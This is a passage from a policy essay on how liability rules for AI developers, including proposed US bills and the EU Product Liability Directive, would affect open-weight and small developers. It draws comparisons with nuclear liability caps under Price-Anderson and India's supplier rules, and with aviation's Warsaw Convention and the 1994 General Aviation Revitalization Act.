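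Closed developers could also be liable for harm caused by open models. The bill covers the developer of any model that someone used for "distillation," which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. If a rival distilled a closed model and published the copy, and a catastrophe followed, the closed developer might share the liability unless its contribution was too remote.

A separate clause makes a developer that publishes weights liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes from any use of the model or its descendants within five years of release. Victims have six years from discovering the injury to sue. If the harm occurred and came to light on the last day of the fifth year, they could sue until eleven years after release.

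This clause may be gentler than the general rule, which has no five-year limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable. But the bill doesn't say that the special clause replaces the general one, so victims could try to rely on both. The clause also uses the term "high-capability AI model," which the bill never properly defines.

Meta, which the summary names as a covered company, is the clearest example of an open-weight developer the bill is meant to apply to. The bill could also apply to Amazon and the large Chinese developers, depending on how much computation they have used. It does not require anyone to disclose that figure, so victims might have to sue to find out whether the bill applied.

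Exempting startups from liability would not help them much if the bill led Meta to stop publishing the models they build on.

### The companion product liability bill

The institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would cover much smaller developers. Its definition uses "or" where the first bill uses "and," so anyone who develops, maintains or controls a sufficiently capable model counts as a frontier developer, whatever the model cost to train. The model only has to be general-purpose and capable of causing harms such as death or serious injury if it operated without meaningful human control. A volunteer group could qualify, since the bill counts unincorporated associations as persons.

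Victims would have to show that the model was defective. A developer could defend itself by proving that someone else's substantial alteration of the model caused the harm. But routine fine-tuning does not count as substantial, and neither does a change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable." It is widely known that people strip safeguards from open models, so the defense would rarely help open-weight developers when this causes harm, which is when they need it most.

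### Europe's revised directive

The European Union treats open-source developers differently depending on whether they act commercially. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products first marketed from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. According to its introductory recitals, which explain the rules, AI system providers count as manufacturers.

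The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a model as a hobby should therefore be exempt. But according to the IAPP (2024), supplying a product without charge can still be commercial, and so, in certain instances, can supplying software in exchange for personal data. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service would have trouble claiming the exemption.

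A business that builds an exempt model into its own product is liable for defects in the model, so a victim can sue the company that made money from it.

Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and markets it becomes the manufacturer of the new version. The original developer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. It loses that defense if the modification was within its "control," which includes consenting to it. A victim could argue that a license inviting everyone to modify a model is consent, and a developer could answer that it never approved this particular change. Courts will have to decide, and their decision could matter more to open-weight developers than the exemption does.

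The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. The revised directive drops that option and forbids national laws and contracts from limiting what injured people can recover under it. Member states therefore cannot attract AI developers by offering a cap on these claims. Most claims expire ten years after a product reaches the market, twice the Future of Life Institute's five-year period.

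During negotiations, lawmakers considered exempting small software makers from liability as long as another company was liable for the damage, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, but the final text still lets victims sue them. Under the directive, a larger company that builds a small firm's software into its product can sign a binding contract not to seek reimbursement from that firm. An open-weight startup might get this protection from a customer that signs a contract, but someone who downloads its model without one has no reason to offer it.

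The directive covers only injuries to people and damage to their data and non-professional property, so companies whose machines the worm damaged would have to rely on other law. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left.

The three texts draw the line between small and large developers in different places.

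| Developer | Strict liability bill | Product liability bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers sharing a model free | Exempt in practice | Possibly covered | Exempt if non-commercial |
| Startup with a $50m training run | Exempt | Covered if the model is capable enough | Covered |
| Large company with a run above 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Usually covered |

### Developers that American courts cannot easily reach

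Most of the money that American businesses spend on open models goes to Chinese developers. The strict liability bill applies to any model used in the state, so on paper it would cover the largest of these developers. Damages would be harder to collect, because a developer that only posts files from abroad may have no American assets, and an American host that runs the model may owe the developer no royalties for victims to seize.

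A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would let victims hold the business that deployed a model liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. Foreign developers would also have to name an American agent to receive legal papers, but this would not provide money to compensate victims. The Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the bill in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

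The Durbin-Hawley rule would give businesses a strong reason to choose a model from a rich American company. If a bank used Meta's model without misusing or substantially modifying it, Meta would be liable for the model's defects and the court would dismiss the bank from the case. If the bank used Moonshot's Kimi, it might have to pay the damages Moonshot owed. The bank would face the same risk with a model from a small American developer that had gone bankrupt, so a rule aimed partly at foreign companies would also hurt new American ones.

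A cap would reduce this effect, because the deployer owes only what the developer would have owed. The EU has a similar rule for foreign manufacturers, whose importers are liable alongside them. A European company that brings a Chinese model to market could count as an importer.

### Should irreversible release carry more liability?

Supporters of strict liability can argue that the open-weight developers' complaint is a reason to hold them liable. If a developer cannot correct a mistake after release, the decision to publish is its last chance to prevent the harm, and the threat of paying damages gives it a reason to be careful then. On this view, giving up control of a model should not reduce what its developer owes.

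*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) disputes the idea that open models are uniquely dangerous. It cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one that customers could fine-tune. Keeping weights private therefore does not prevent this attack. But both models are old, and open-weight developers still have fewer ways to limit the damage, because a closed developer can inspect customers' fine-tuning data and stop offering the service if something goes wrong.

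The better argument for limiting open-weight developers' liability is that they give away most of the value they create, so strict liability would make them pay for the harm while keeping little of the benefit. The Institute for Law & AI defends strict liability on the ground that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good defense when a developer also collects much of the value it creates, as a closed developer can by charging for access.

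Suppose an open model is worth $500 million a year to its users, causes $70 million of expected harm and earns its developer $20 million. The public is better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $50 million a year by publishing it, so liability can stop a useful release. Immunity can allow a harmful release, because an immune developer would still publish the model and keep its $20 million if the expected harm were $700 million.

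Strict liability also deters rich publishers more than those with too few assets to pay damages, so the riskiest releases might move to companies with less to lose, as some oil shipping did after 1990.

Negligence law can account for the irreversibility of an open release without making developers pay for every disaster. A court could expect more testing before an open release than before a closed one, including tests of the model with its safeguards removed. But if a disaster happened despite that testing, the victims would go uncompensated.

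### Whether a cap would help

A large company that publishes its model weights could gain more from a liability cap than a company of the same size that keeps its weights private. Under joint and several liability, a court can make the company pay the shares of damages owed by hobbyists and criminals who have no money, and a cap limits how much it pays. A cap that applied separately to each event would help less, because one published model could be involved in several disasters over the years.

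Volunteers, nonprofits and small startups would gain more from a rule that let a judge dismiss a lawsuit before lawyers had to argue about who made which changes to the model.

Slater proposes basing duties on what a developer knows and controls. California applied a similar idea to its 2025 law requiring operating-system providers to collect users' ages. After open-source groups objected, legislators excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a license that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

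A liability rule for AI could hold developers responsible for defects they should have found before release, and hold whoever later altered the model responsible for the alteration. Other industries have comparable rules, such as those for suppliers of implant materials and people who build aircraft at home.

An exemption that depends only on a model's license would protect Meta as fully as a volunteer, and it would reward a large company for giving up control of a dangerous model. The EU's test of commercial activity better separates companies like Meta from volunteers, but a startup that sells support for its open model is still exposed to liability.

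Whether open-weight developers can qualify for a safe harbor depends on its conditions. A small developer could test its model before release and publish the results if it could afford the tests. But no open-weight developer, even one as rich as Meta, could meet a requirement to monitor every user or be able to withdraw the model.

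## Nuclear power: entry, suppliers and concentration under a cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American nuclear industry pays after a reactor accident. Its almost seventy years in force show what can happen to competition under a cap. The act probably helped bring private companies into the industry. The industry later shrank to two American makers of large reactors and a few big operators, but construction costs and electricity deregulation explain that better than the cap does.

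### What the reactor makers told Congress

Congress ended the federal monopoly on reactors in 1954. That year Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned a congressional committee that an accident could cost more than any one contractor or insurer owned. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the federal nuclear regulator, he wanted companies to buy as much insurance as they could and the government to cover the rest.

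The companies disagreed at first about how urgently they needed a law. In 1955 General Electric wanted one promptly, while Westinghouse was willing to wait for insurers to finish studying the problem. Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, said it was large enough to start on a reactor anyway, but that the lack of cover might seriously deter smaller companies. People who defend caps for the sake of AI startups now make much the same argument.

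By March 1956 Consolidated Edison had hardened its position. It would build its reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction. Insurers were still organizing pools, which by May could offer $60 million to $65 million per site. That was at least four times the most they had ever offered another industry, but the companies said it would not be enough for a catastrophe.

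At hearings that May, Charles Weaver of Westinghouse complained that the indemnities in its naval reactor contracts depended on available funds and did not cover its suppliers. McCune wanted the new law to cover government facilities too. Both statements appear in Brown's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021), written for a group of contractors that wanted the protection renewed. In a 1978 Supreme Court opinion upholding the act, Chief Justice Warren Burger described the industry's 1956 and 1957 testimony as "categorical unwillingness" to take part without a limit on liability.

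Companies that want protection have a reason to exaggerate how much they need it, and a later lapse in Price-Anderson cover showed that some contractors would work without it. From August 1987 to August 1988, the government had no authority to offer new cover. General Electric, which had large businesses outside nuclear power to protect, told the Department of Energy that it would not accept one nuclear contract without the cover. But the University of California signed new contracts to run three national laboratories, and two other contractors renewed theirs. All of them could get a weaker government indemnity, so none had to choose between a cap and no protection.

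### The bargain of 1957

Under the original act, a utility had to buy the private insurance available, then about $60 million. The government would pay up to $500 million more, and nobody in the industry was liable for damage beyond the $560 million total. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, preferred government cover with no ceiling. *Nuclear Power* (Bradley, 2026) reports that a 1957 government study put the property damage from a severe accident as high as $7 billion.

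The government charged $30 a year for each megawatt of a reactor's heat output, or about $90,000 for a large commercial reactor. Because the fee was proportional to output, it gave large operators no advantage. Chet Holifield, the only committee member who dissented in 1956, objected that the bill would let private companies take undue risks with public safety.

The act also protected companies that designed, built or supplied parts for a reactor. Johnson (1990) explains in *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* that one of the main reasons was to shield small suppliers with few assets. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected in 1975 that the same rule shielded Westinghouse and General Electric, which could have paid a great deal in damages.

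Both descriptions are accurate. In dollars, the largest companies gained far more than a valve maker worth $5 million could. But before the act, contractors had to negotiate indemnities separately at each level of the supply chain, and the terms varied. A small supplier was in a poor position to demand one from Westinghouse. The act's automatic cover gave it the same protection without negotiation.

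### Entry after 1957

Reactor orders under the cap grew from six in the 1950s to 88 in the 1960s and 155 in the 1970s, according to *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* (1990), a law journal note. The trial judge in the case that reached Burger's court found it substantially likely that Duke Power could not finish or run two planned nuclear plants without the act. The judge relied heavily on testimony from industry executives.

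The timing suggests that the cap alone was not enough. General Electric had sold only three reactors by the end of 1962, five years after the act passed. Sales rose sharply after the company agreed in 1963 to build a plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million and cover any overrun. Westinghouse matched the offer. Utilities ordered seven reactors in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 27 in 1967.

Bradley estimates that the two companies may have lost as much as $1 billion on these fixed-price plants. Few potential rivals could have absorbed such losses. The cap removed a risk that frightened every company, and the two richest manufacturers then used their financial strength to win customers.

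Two other American companies, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, also sold large water-cooled reactors during the boom. General Atomic sold a gas-cooled design. Allis-Chalmers and Atomics International built small early plants and then left the business. The same liability cap applied to all of them.

### Who pays today

The government no longer covers accidents at large commercial reactors. In 1975 Congress decided that reactor owners should share the cost, and by 1982 there were enough reactors for the owners' contributions to replace the government's $500 million in coverage.

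The system now has two layers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor with at least 100 megawatts of electrical capacity owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million, or $165.9 million with a surcharge. No reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million a year. With 95 reactors covered as of February 2025, the total comes to about $16.3 billion:

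$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) = about $16.3 billion

Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage above the cap. The industry has never paid the shared charge, because no accident has used up a site's private insurance. Claims from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the most expensive so far, came to about $71 million.

The insurance requirement favors sites with several reactors, because a site with three needs only one $500 million policy, the same as a site with one. Large fleets get no discount on the shared charge, which an operator owes for each reactor. After one accident, Constellation, the largest American operator, could owe about $3.5 billion for its 21 reactors, while a company with a single reactor could owe $165.9 million.

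A small reactor can fare much worse or much better than a large one, depending on whether its capacity is above or below 100 megawatts. Above that threshold, its owner owes the same full charge toward accidents at other reactors as the owner of a large one. Below it, the owner owes nothing toward accidents elsewhere and needs between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's capacity and how many people live nearby. The government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million, continuing for these small reactors the cover it introduced in 1957.

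Congress made another exception for plants built from several modules. Such a plant counts as one reactor if each module has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and the plant's total capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts.

| Plant | Electrical capacity | Most it could owe for one accident elsewhere | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large reactor | 1,000 MW | $165.9m | $0.17m |
| One 120 MW reactor | 120 MW | $165.9m | $1.38m |
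| Six 120 MW modules | 720 MW | $165.9m | $0.23m |
| Six 77 MW modules | 462 MW | $0 | $0 |

Without the module rule, the plant with six 120-megawatt units could owe about $996 million. The last row matches a design by NuScale, a developer of small reactors. One insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover all six units. These rules hurt the company that wants to start with a single reactor just over 100 megawatts, because it could owe eight times as much per megawatt as the owner of a large reactor.

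### Is the shared charge a barrier or a subsidy?

The charge costs a poor operator more than it would pay if it faced only its own accidents, while the cap saves a rich operator money. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a one-in-100,000 chance every year of an accident that does $30 billion of damage. Two operators each have a single reactor with $500 million of insurance, but one has $1 billion in assets and the other has $100 billion.

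With no cap and no sharing, the poorer operator would lose its $1 billion if its own reactor failed, an expected cost of $10,000 a year. The richer one would pay $29.5 billion, or $295,000 a year on average. Under the present system, either could owe $158 million, leaving out the surcharge, after an accident at any of the 95 reactors:

95 × (1 ÷ 100,000) × $158 million = about $150,000 a year

| Operator's assets | Expected yearly payment alone, no cap | Expected yearly payment under the present system |
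|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| $100bn | $295,000 | $150,000 |

The poorer operator's expected payment rises fifteenfold because it can no longer leave victims to bear nearly all the harm. It must also pay for the mistakes of companies it doesn't control, and a careful operator owes as much as a careless one. In return, a liability bill that would have ruined it becomes one it can pay over about seven years.

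None of this is much of a barrier to entry. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $394 million at five cents each. The expected charge is therefore about 0.04% of revenue, and would still be under 0.4% if accidents were ten times as likely. New operators also don't have to pay the money into a fund before they enter.

The cap still subsidizes reactor operators as a group. In this example, victims would receive about $15.5 billion of the $30 billion they lost, unless Congress paid the rest. The subsidy helps the nuclear industry as a whole, at the expense of accident victims and competing power plants, more than it helps one reactor owner over another.

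### How large the subsidy is

Nobody has a reliable figure for the subsidy. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) used the premiums operators paid for their existing insurance to estimate what insurers would charge to cover damage above the cap. The estimates reached $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars, according to the economist Anthony Heyes in the magazine *Regulation* (2002).

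Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found in 1998 that Dubin and Rothwell had misread how the insurance worked. Correcting the error cut the estimate to about a tenth, or roughly $3.3 million per reactor per year at the top of the range. At that upper figure, the total for the 103 reactors then covered fell from $3.4 billion a year to $340 million.

Heyes also doubted his own correction, because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a catastrophe and set the premium accordingly. He thought nobody knew those odds, and called the situation "symmetric ignorance." He added that the true figure could easily be ten times his estimate, and that Rothwell also wanted to re-examine the method.

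His article also says the corrected analysis implies a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. That estimate doesn't follow from the much smaller annual figures, and the two cannot both be right. For the 1,000-megawatt reactor above, $3.3 million a year is only about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $33 million is about 0.4 cents. A subsidy of 2 to 3 cents would be worth $158 million to $237 million a year.

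The uncertainty matters because the cap's effect on entry depends on how much the subsidy was worth. A subsidy of $3.3 million a year is unlikely to have decided whether a utility built a plant that cost billions. But without the cap, a utility might also have refused to build because no insurer would sell it enough cover at any price, and the estimates don't measure how often that would have happened.

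### Too much entry

Some critics think the early subsidies brought in too many companies and reactors. Bradley, who writes for a free-market institute and wants Congress to repeal the act, argues that without it the industry would have moved more slowly, trying fewer designs and learning more about the risks before utilities ordered dozens of plants. Instead, the Atomic Energy Commission encouraged several designs at once, and utilities ordered customized versions of them.

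The law journal note makes the related argument that insurers had signaled the danger by refusing to sell much cover, and that Congress overrode that signal. The note contends that if the act had expired after ten years as planned, insurance costs would have slowed construction before the industry got into serious trouble.

The average cost of building a nuclear plant rose from $161 per kilowatt of capacity in 1968–1971 to $2,416 in 1985–1986, without adjusting for inflation. By the late 1980s, 130 of the 249 reactors that American utilities had ever ordered had been canceled, indefinitely deferred, rejected or shut down.

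But the cap was only one reason for the rush. State regulators let utilities earn a return on the capital they invested, so an expensive reactor could bring in more profit than a cheap coal plant. The manufacturers' fixed prices made the early plants look like bargains. Utilities also expected demand for electricity to keep growing by 7% a year, but between 1973 and 1976 it grew by only 2.3%. A company that trusted that forecast might have overbuilt even if it had paid full price for insurance.

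The episode shows why a liability shield should not be judged by how many firms enter soon after it is introduced. Many firms can enter because of a subsidy and leave within fifteen years, while the largest remain.

### Why the industry consolidated

The last American reactor order of the boom came in 1978. With no new plants to sell, the four makers of large reactors could not all survive. The European group ABB bought Combustion Engineering around 1990, and its nuclear business became part of Westinghouse in 2000. Babcock & Wilcox stopped selling large reactors. That left Westinghouse and General Electric, which now works with Hitachi of Japan.

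Manufacturers consolidated because demand disappeared, not because of the liability cap. The cap had applied throughout the boom, when there were more manufacturers, and it continued to protect Babcock & Wilcox after the accident at Three Mile Island, whose reactors the company had supplied. In 2017 Westinghouse went bankrupt because it had promised four reactors in Georgia and South Carolina at a price it couldn't meet. Price-Anderson protects manufacturers from accident claims, so it didn't cover those losses. Two of the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, and the owners abandoned the other two.

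Operators consolidated later and because of electricity deregulation, which Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram studied in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012). For decades, most nuclear utilities owned only one or two reactors and recovered their costs from local customers. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. By the time of the study, three companies controlled more than a third of nuclear capacity. Reactors ran about 10% better after deregulation and consolidation, mainly because they spent less time shut down.

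Cost overruns on nuclear plants had helped cause that deregulation. According to Bradley, utilities raised their prices to pay for expensive reactors, and industrial customers lobbied for the right to buy cheaper power elsewhere. Construction costs therefore contributed to consolidation among manufacturers and operators.

Licensing costs are harder to separate from the cap. Bradley argues that because the act limited liability, federal regulators set safety standards that insurers might otherwise have set. Burger also linked the cap to licensing when he rejected the claim that the cap encouraged carelessness. He cited the detailed review every plant had to pass for a license, and the money a utility would lose if it wrecked its own reactor. If a cap makes strict licensing politically necessary, the fixed cost of a license is part of the cap's effect on small firms. But the regulator would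 probably have required licenses anyway, since Congress had created the licensing system three years before the cap.

### India's experiment with supplier liability

India capped its nuclear operators' liability but left suppliers exposed. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made the operator pay for accidents regardless of fault, up to 15 billion rupees (about $330 million at the time). All of India's operators were then state companies. Lawmakers remembered the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands, and did not want foreign manufacturers to escape responsibility again. So the act let an operator that had compensated victims recover the money from a supplier whose equipment was defective or whose services were substandard. Another clause left room for lawsuits under other laws.

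Westinghouse, General Electric and French manufacturers had hoped to build reactors in India, but none had signed a final construction contract by the time India replaced the law fifteen years later. Indian insurers set up a pool in 2015 that could also cover suppliers, but the companies still did not sign. Rosatom, the Russian state company, kept adding reactors at the Kudankulam plant in southern India, where it had begun work under an older agreement.

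Supplier liability kept out some of the world's largest manufacturers as well as smaller, weaker firms, while a government-backed supplier carried on. Indian component makers also objected to the rule. Large oil companies had similarly planned to pull back from American waters after 1990.

The case is harder to interpret because the foreign projects had other problems. French reactors were expensive and met local protests, and Westinghouse spent part of the period in bankruptcy.

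In December 2025 India passed the SHANTI Act, which opened nuclear power to private Indian companies and replaced the 2010 law. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it or if someone caused the accident on purpose. The act also sets the operator's liability cap by reactor size. The dollar figures below assume 90 rupees to the dollar.

| Size of reactor | Cap in rupees | Approximate cap in dollars |
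|---|---|---|
| Above 3,600 MW | 3,000 crore | $333m |
| 1,500 to 3,600 MW | 1,500 crore | $167m |
| 750 to 1,500 MW | 750 crore | $83m |
| 150 to 750 MW | 300 crore | $33m |
| Up to 150 MW | 100 crore | $11m |

The old cap was worth nothing to an operator with only $100 million in assets. If that operator ran one of the smallest reactors, the new cap would let it survive the claims from an accident. A conglomerate would gain more in dollars, as the three-firm example showed for any low cap.

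The supplier rule may still matter more than the operator's cap, because manufacturers were the ones that had stayed away. A reactor takes years to plan and build, so one year is too soon to judge from operating plants whether the new law has attracted manufacturers. Signed construction contracts would be the earliest solid evidence. If foreign companies sign them now, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the liability change and how much to the opening to private owners, because India made both changes at once.

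### What carries over to AI developers

The treatment of suppliers is the part of the nuclear example that applies best to AI. Small companies that sell data, testing or software to AI developers could gain from automatic protection, as small makers of reactor parts did, because they are badly placed to negotiate it. The largest suppliers of chips and cloud computing could also gain, and Nader's objection would apply to them.

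The Price-Anderson Act places liability on the company that runs a reactor and frees the company that designed it. If an AI law copied the act exactly, startups that build products on other companies' models would carry the liability, and the frontier developers would be free of it. A bank that ran an AI agent on Anthropic's model, for example, would be the closest equivalent of the utility, and Anthropic would be the closest equivalent of General Electric, the reactor designer. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would reverse this by placing liability on the developer.

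A shared charge would also work differently in AI. When Congress introduced it for nuclear power, utilities mostly served separate territories, so paying for another utility's accident did not help a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a careful developer would be paying for a direct rival's mistake. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. A flat charge spread across 95 reactors barely affects the owner of one, but if ten developers split a $15 billion layer equally, each could owe $1.5 billion. That is more than the smallest firm in the earlier examples owns, so the charge could bankrupt an entrant.

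Regulators can count and locate reactors, but an open-weight model may have thousands of copies and altered versions, so a charge per model would require deciding which ones count. The 100-megawatt threshold also shows how much depends on where lawmakers set the cutoff, and training computation is at least as awkward a measure as electrical capacity.

A nuclear reactor needs a federal license to operate, but an AI developer can release a model without one. A liability cap would therefore leave AI developers with less reason to be careful than reactor operators have under the nuclear cap. Congress might respond by requiring licenses, which could cost a new developer more than the cap saves it.

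Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act to help a new industry for ten years. It has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and new reactors can now qualify until the end of 2065. Once established, the companies that could not have started without this protection lobbied to keep it.

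## Aviation: protection for airlines and for makers of small aircraft

From the 1930s, an international treaty limited what airlines paid injured passengers, and in 1994 an American law ended most suits against manufacturers over old small aircraft. The treaty treated large and small airlines much alike, and the industry became concentrated for other reasons. The 1994 law saved established manufacturers the most money, but a newer company now sells more small piston-engine aircraft than any of them.

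### A limit for each passenger

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited what airlines owed passengers on international flights. Airlines were small then, and supporters of a limit argued that investors would stay away if one crash could ruin a company. The treaty capped liability at 125,000 gold francs per passenger, about $4,900 at the time, unless the airline had committed willful misconduct. In return, passengers no longer had to prove negligence, and an airline could avoid liability only by showing that it had taken all necessary precautions.

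This limit was low enough that it could keep a small airline solvent after a crash. Suppose an airline with $100,000 in assets lost a plane with 12 people aboard, and courts would otherwise have awarded $25,000 per death. Claims of $300,000 would have bankrupted it, but under the treaty it owed at most $58,800. A larger airline saved more in total but about the same per ticket, because ten times as many flights meant about ten times as many crashes.

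It is less clear that the young industry needed the limit. The treaty never applied to domestic flights, yet the American domestic market grew into the largest in the world. But American airlines had other help, including government mail contracts and, in some states, caps on damages for any wrongful death.

American officials came to believe that the treaty's limits were far too low. In 1966, after the United States gave notice that it would leave the treaty, airlines agreed to a limit of $75,000 per passenger on flights to, from or through the country. Many airlines voluntarily gave up their limits in the 1990s.

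The Montreal Convention of 1999, which took effect in 2003, replaced the old system with two tiers. The airline pays proven losses up to about $200,000 per passenger even if it was careful. Above that, its liability has no limit, but it can avoid paying the excess by proving it was not negligent. Airlines must also carry adequate insurance.

### Why airlines became concentrated

The American domestic market became concentrated under route regulation and again after deregulation, though the treaty's limits did not apply to it in either period. In 1938 Congress gave the existing airlines permanent rights to their routes and created a federal board to control entry. Over the next forty years the board admitted no new major airline, while mergers cut the original 16 to about ten. Pairs of governments negotiated which airlines could fly international routes.

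Congress deregulated domestic routes in 1978. Dozens of airlines entered the market, but most of them failed or merged, and four companies now carry most domestic passengers. Liability limits cannot explain either the entry or the mergers.

The limits did not guarantee an incumbent's survival either. Pan Am flew almost entirely on international routes until 1980, so the treaty covered a larger share of its business than of any other large American airline's, but Pan Am still closed in 1991.

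Unlimited liability did not stop new airlines from entering the market either. The European Union ended the limits for its own airlines in 1998, and Wizz Air, which began flying in 2004, became one of Europe's largest low-cost carriers. By then insurers could use decades of crash records to set premiums, but they have no comparable records for AI.

When losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001, exceeded the airlines' insurance, Congress capped the airlines' liability for that day at the coverage they already had. The Warsaw Convention's liability limits would not have applied to claims from people on the ground.

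### The Act of 1994

The General Aviation Revitalization Act protects manufacturers of aircraft that have fewer than 20 passenger seats and are not in scheduled passenger service. Nobody can sue a manufacturer over an accident that happens more than 18 years after it delivered the aircraft. For a new part, a separate 18-year period starts on the day of installation.

The Act does not cap damages. A manufacturer still faces unlimited liability for a ten-year-old aircraft and usually none for a twenty-year-old one. AVweb's *GARA* lists four exceptions:

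- the manufacturer knowingly concealed information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA);
- the victim was not aboard the aircraft;
- the victim was a patient receiving emergency treatment;
- the manufacturer had given a written warranty.

Congress passed the Act after production had collapsed. The figures below cover airplanes made in the United States and come from two General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reports, the *2018 Annual Report* and the *General Aviation Aircraft Shipment Report* (2026).

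| Year | All airplanes | Piston | Business jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 | 17,032 | 231 |
| 1982 | 4,266 | 3,549 | 259 |
| 1985 | 2,029 | 1,563 | 145 |
| 1994 | 929 | 499 | 222 |
| 2000 | 2,816 | 1,913 | 588 |
| 2007 | 3,279 | 2,174 | 815 |
| 2010 | 1,334 | 746 | 364 |
| 2025 | 2,316 | 1,290 | 580 |

The Government Accountability Office's *General Aviation* (2001) and a Commerce Department series, *Shipments of Complete U.S. Aircraft, 1971-2005*, both put U.S. shipments of general aviation aircraft in 1994 at 928.

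Makers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits for their industry's decline. A study for their association found that the industry's paid claims and defense costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Cessna, the best-known maker, stopped building piston models in the mid-1980s. Its rival Piper was in bankruptcy by 1991, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024).

In 1987 Beech, Cessna and Piper said that liability cost them between $70,000 and $100,000 for every aircraft they built. Single-engine piston aircraft sold for an average of $112,000 in 1990. Much of the high cost per aircraft resulted from the slump in production, because much of the liability came from aircraft built long before and did not fall when production did. A liability cost of $210 million comes to about $140,000 for each of the 1,495 aircraft made in 1986, but would have been less than $12,000 for each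 of the 17,811 made in 1978.

### The burden of an old fleet

Small aircraft carry unusually long-tail liability, which is exposure to claims that arise years after a product's sale, because owners keep them flying for decades. Cessna and Piper had been making aircraft since 1927 and Beech since 1932, and before the Act people could sue them over any aircraft they had ever built. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used the federal aircraft registry to show that 65% of general aviation aircraft were already too old for a suit against the manufacturer on the day the Act passed, and that the share rose to about 85% over the next decade.

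A rough calculation shows how unevenly this helped manufacturers. In the mid-1980s, costs were $210 million a year for about 200,000 active aircraft, or roughly $1,000 per aircraft. If this cost stays the same as an aircraft ages, and each one flies for 40 years, the claims over a new aircraft's life are worth $13,300 at the time of sale, discounted at 7% a year. The Act removes the last 22 years of claims, which are worth $3,300 of that.

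| | Established maker | New maker |
|---|---|---|
| Old aircraft still flying | 100,000 | 0 |
| Yearly cost of claims before the Act | $100m | $0 |
| Saved in the first year | $65m | $0 |
| Saved over the life of each new aircraft | $3,300 | $3,300 |

The established maker saves $65 million immediately, without building anything, while the new maker saves only about 3% of the price of each aircraft it sells.

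This also complicates the claim that the tail stopped production. Closing a production line did not end Cessna's liability for its old aircraft, so a rational manufacturer should have based its decision about whether to keep building on the claims it expected from the next aircraft. By this estimate, those were much smaller than $70,000.

But the estimate could be too low, since claims had been rising fast and nobody knew how high they would go. Liability for aircraft sold decades ago can also make it hard for a weak company to raise money, because investors don't want to pay for those accidents. This liability was probably more dangerous to Piper than to Cessna, which had a richer parent company.

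After the Act, lawsuits fell sharply. One large manufacturer told GAO that it had about 80 open suits, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. Cessna's general counsel estimated in 1997 that new suits had fallen by more than half compared with the five years before the Act, according to Helland and Tabarrok.

The Act may have moved some of the liability to smaller businesses. AVweb reports that considerable exposure shifted to other general aviation companies, but Helland and Tabarrok note that distributors and lessors can typically use the same defenses as the manufacturer.

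The final version of the same research compared aircraft before and after they turned 18, the age at which the owner loses the right to sue but the design stays the same. Accidents became about 13.6% less likely after that age, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). The working paper found that pilots of exempt aircraft flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. AI users might not respond the same way, because a careless pilot risks his own life, while someone who misuses a model usually harms other people.

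### Recession, fuel, taxes and used aircraft

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90% fall in sales to rising liability costs. The timing makes it hard to blame liability for that much of the fall. About 80% of the fall between 1978 and 1994 had happened by 1982, and over 93% by 1985, before Cessna stopped making piston aircraft.

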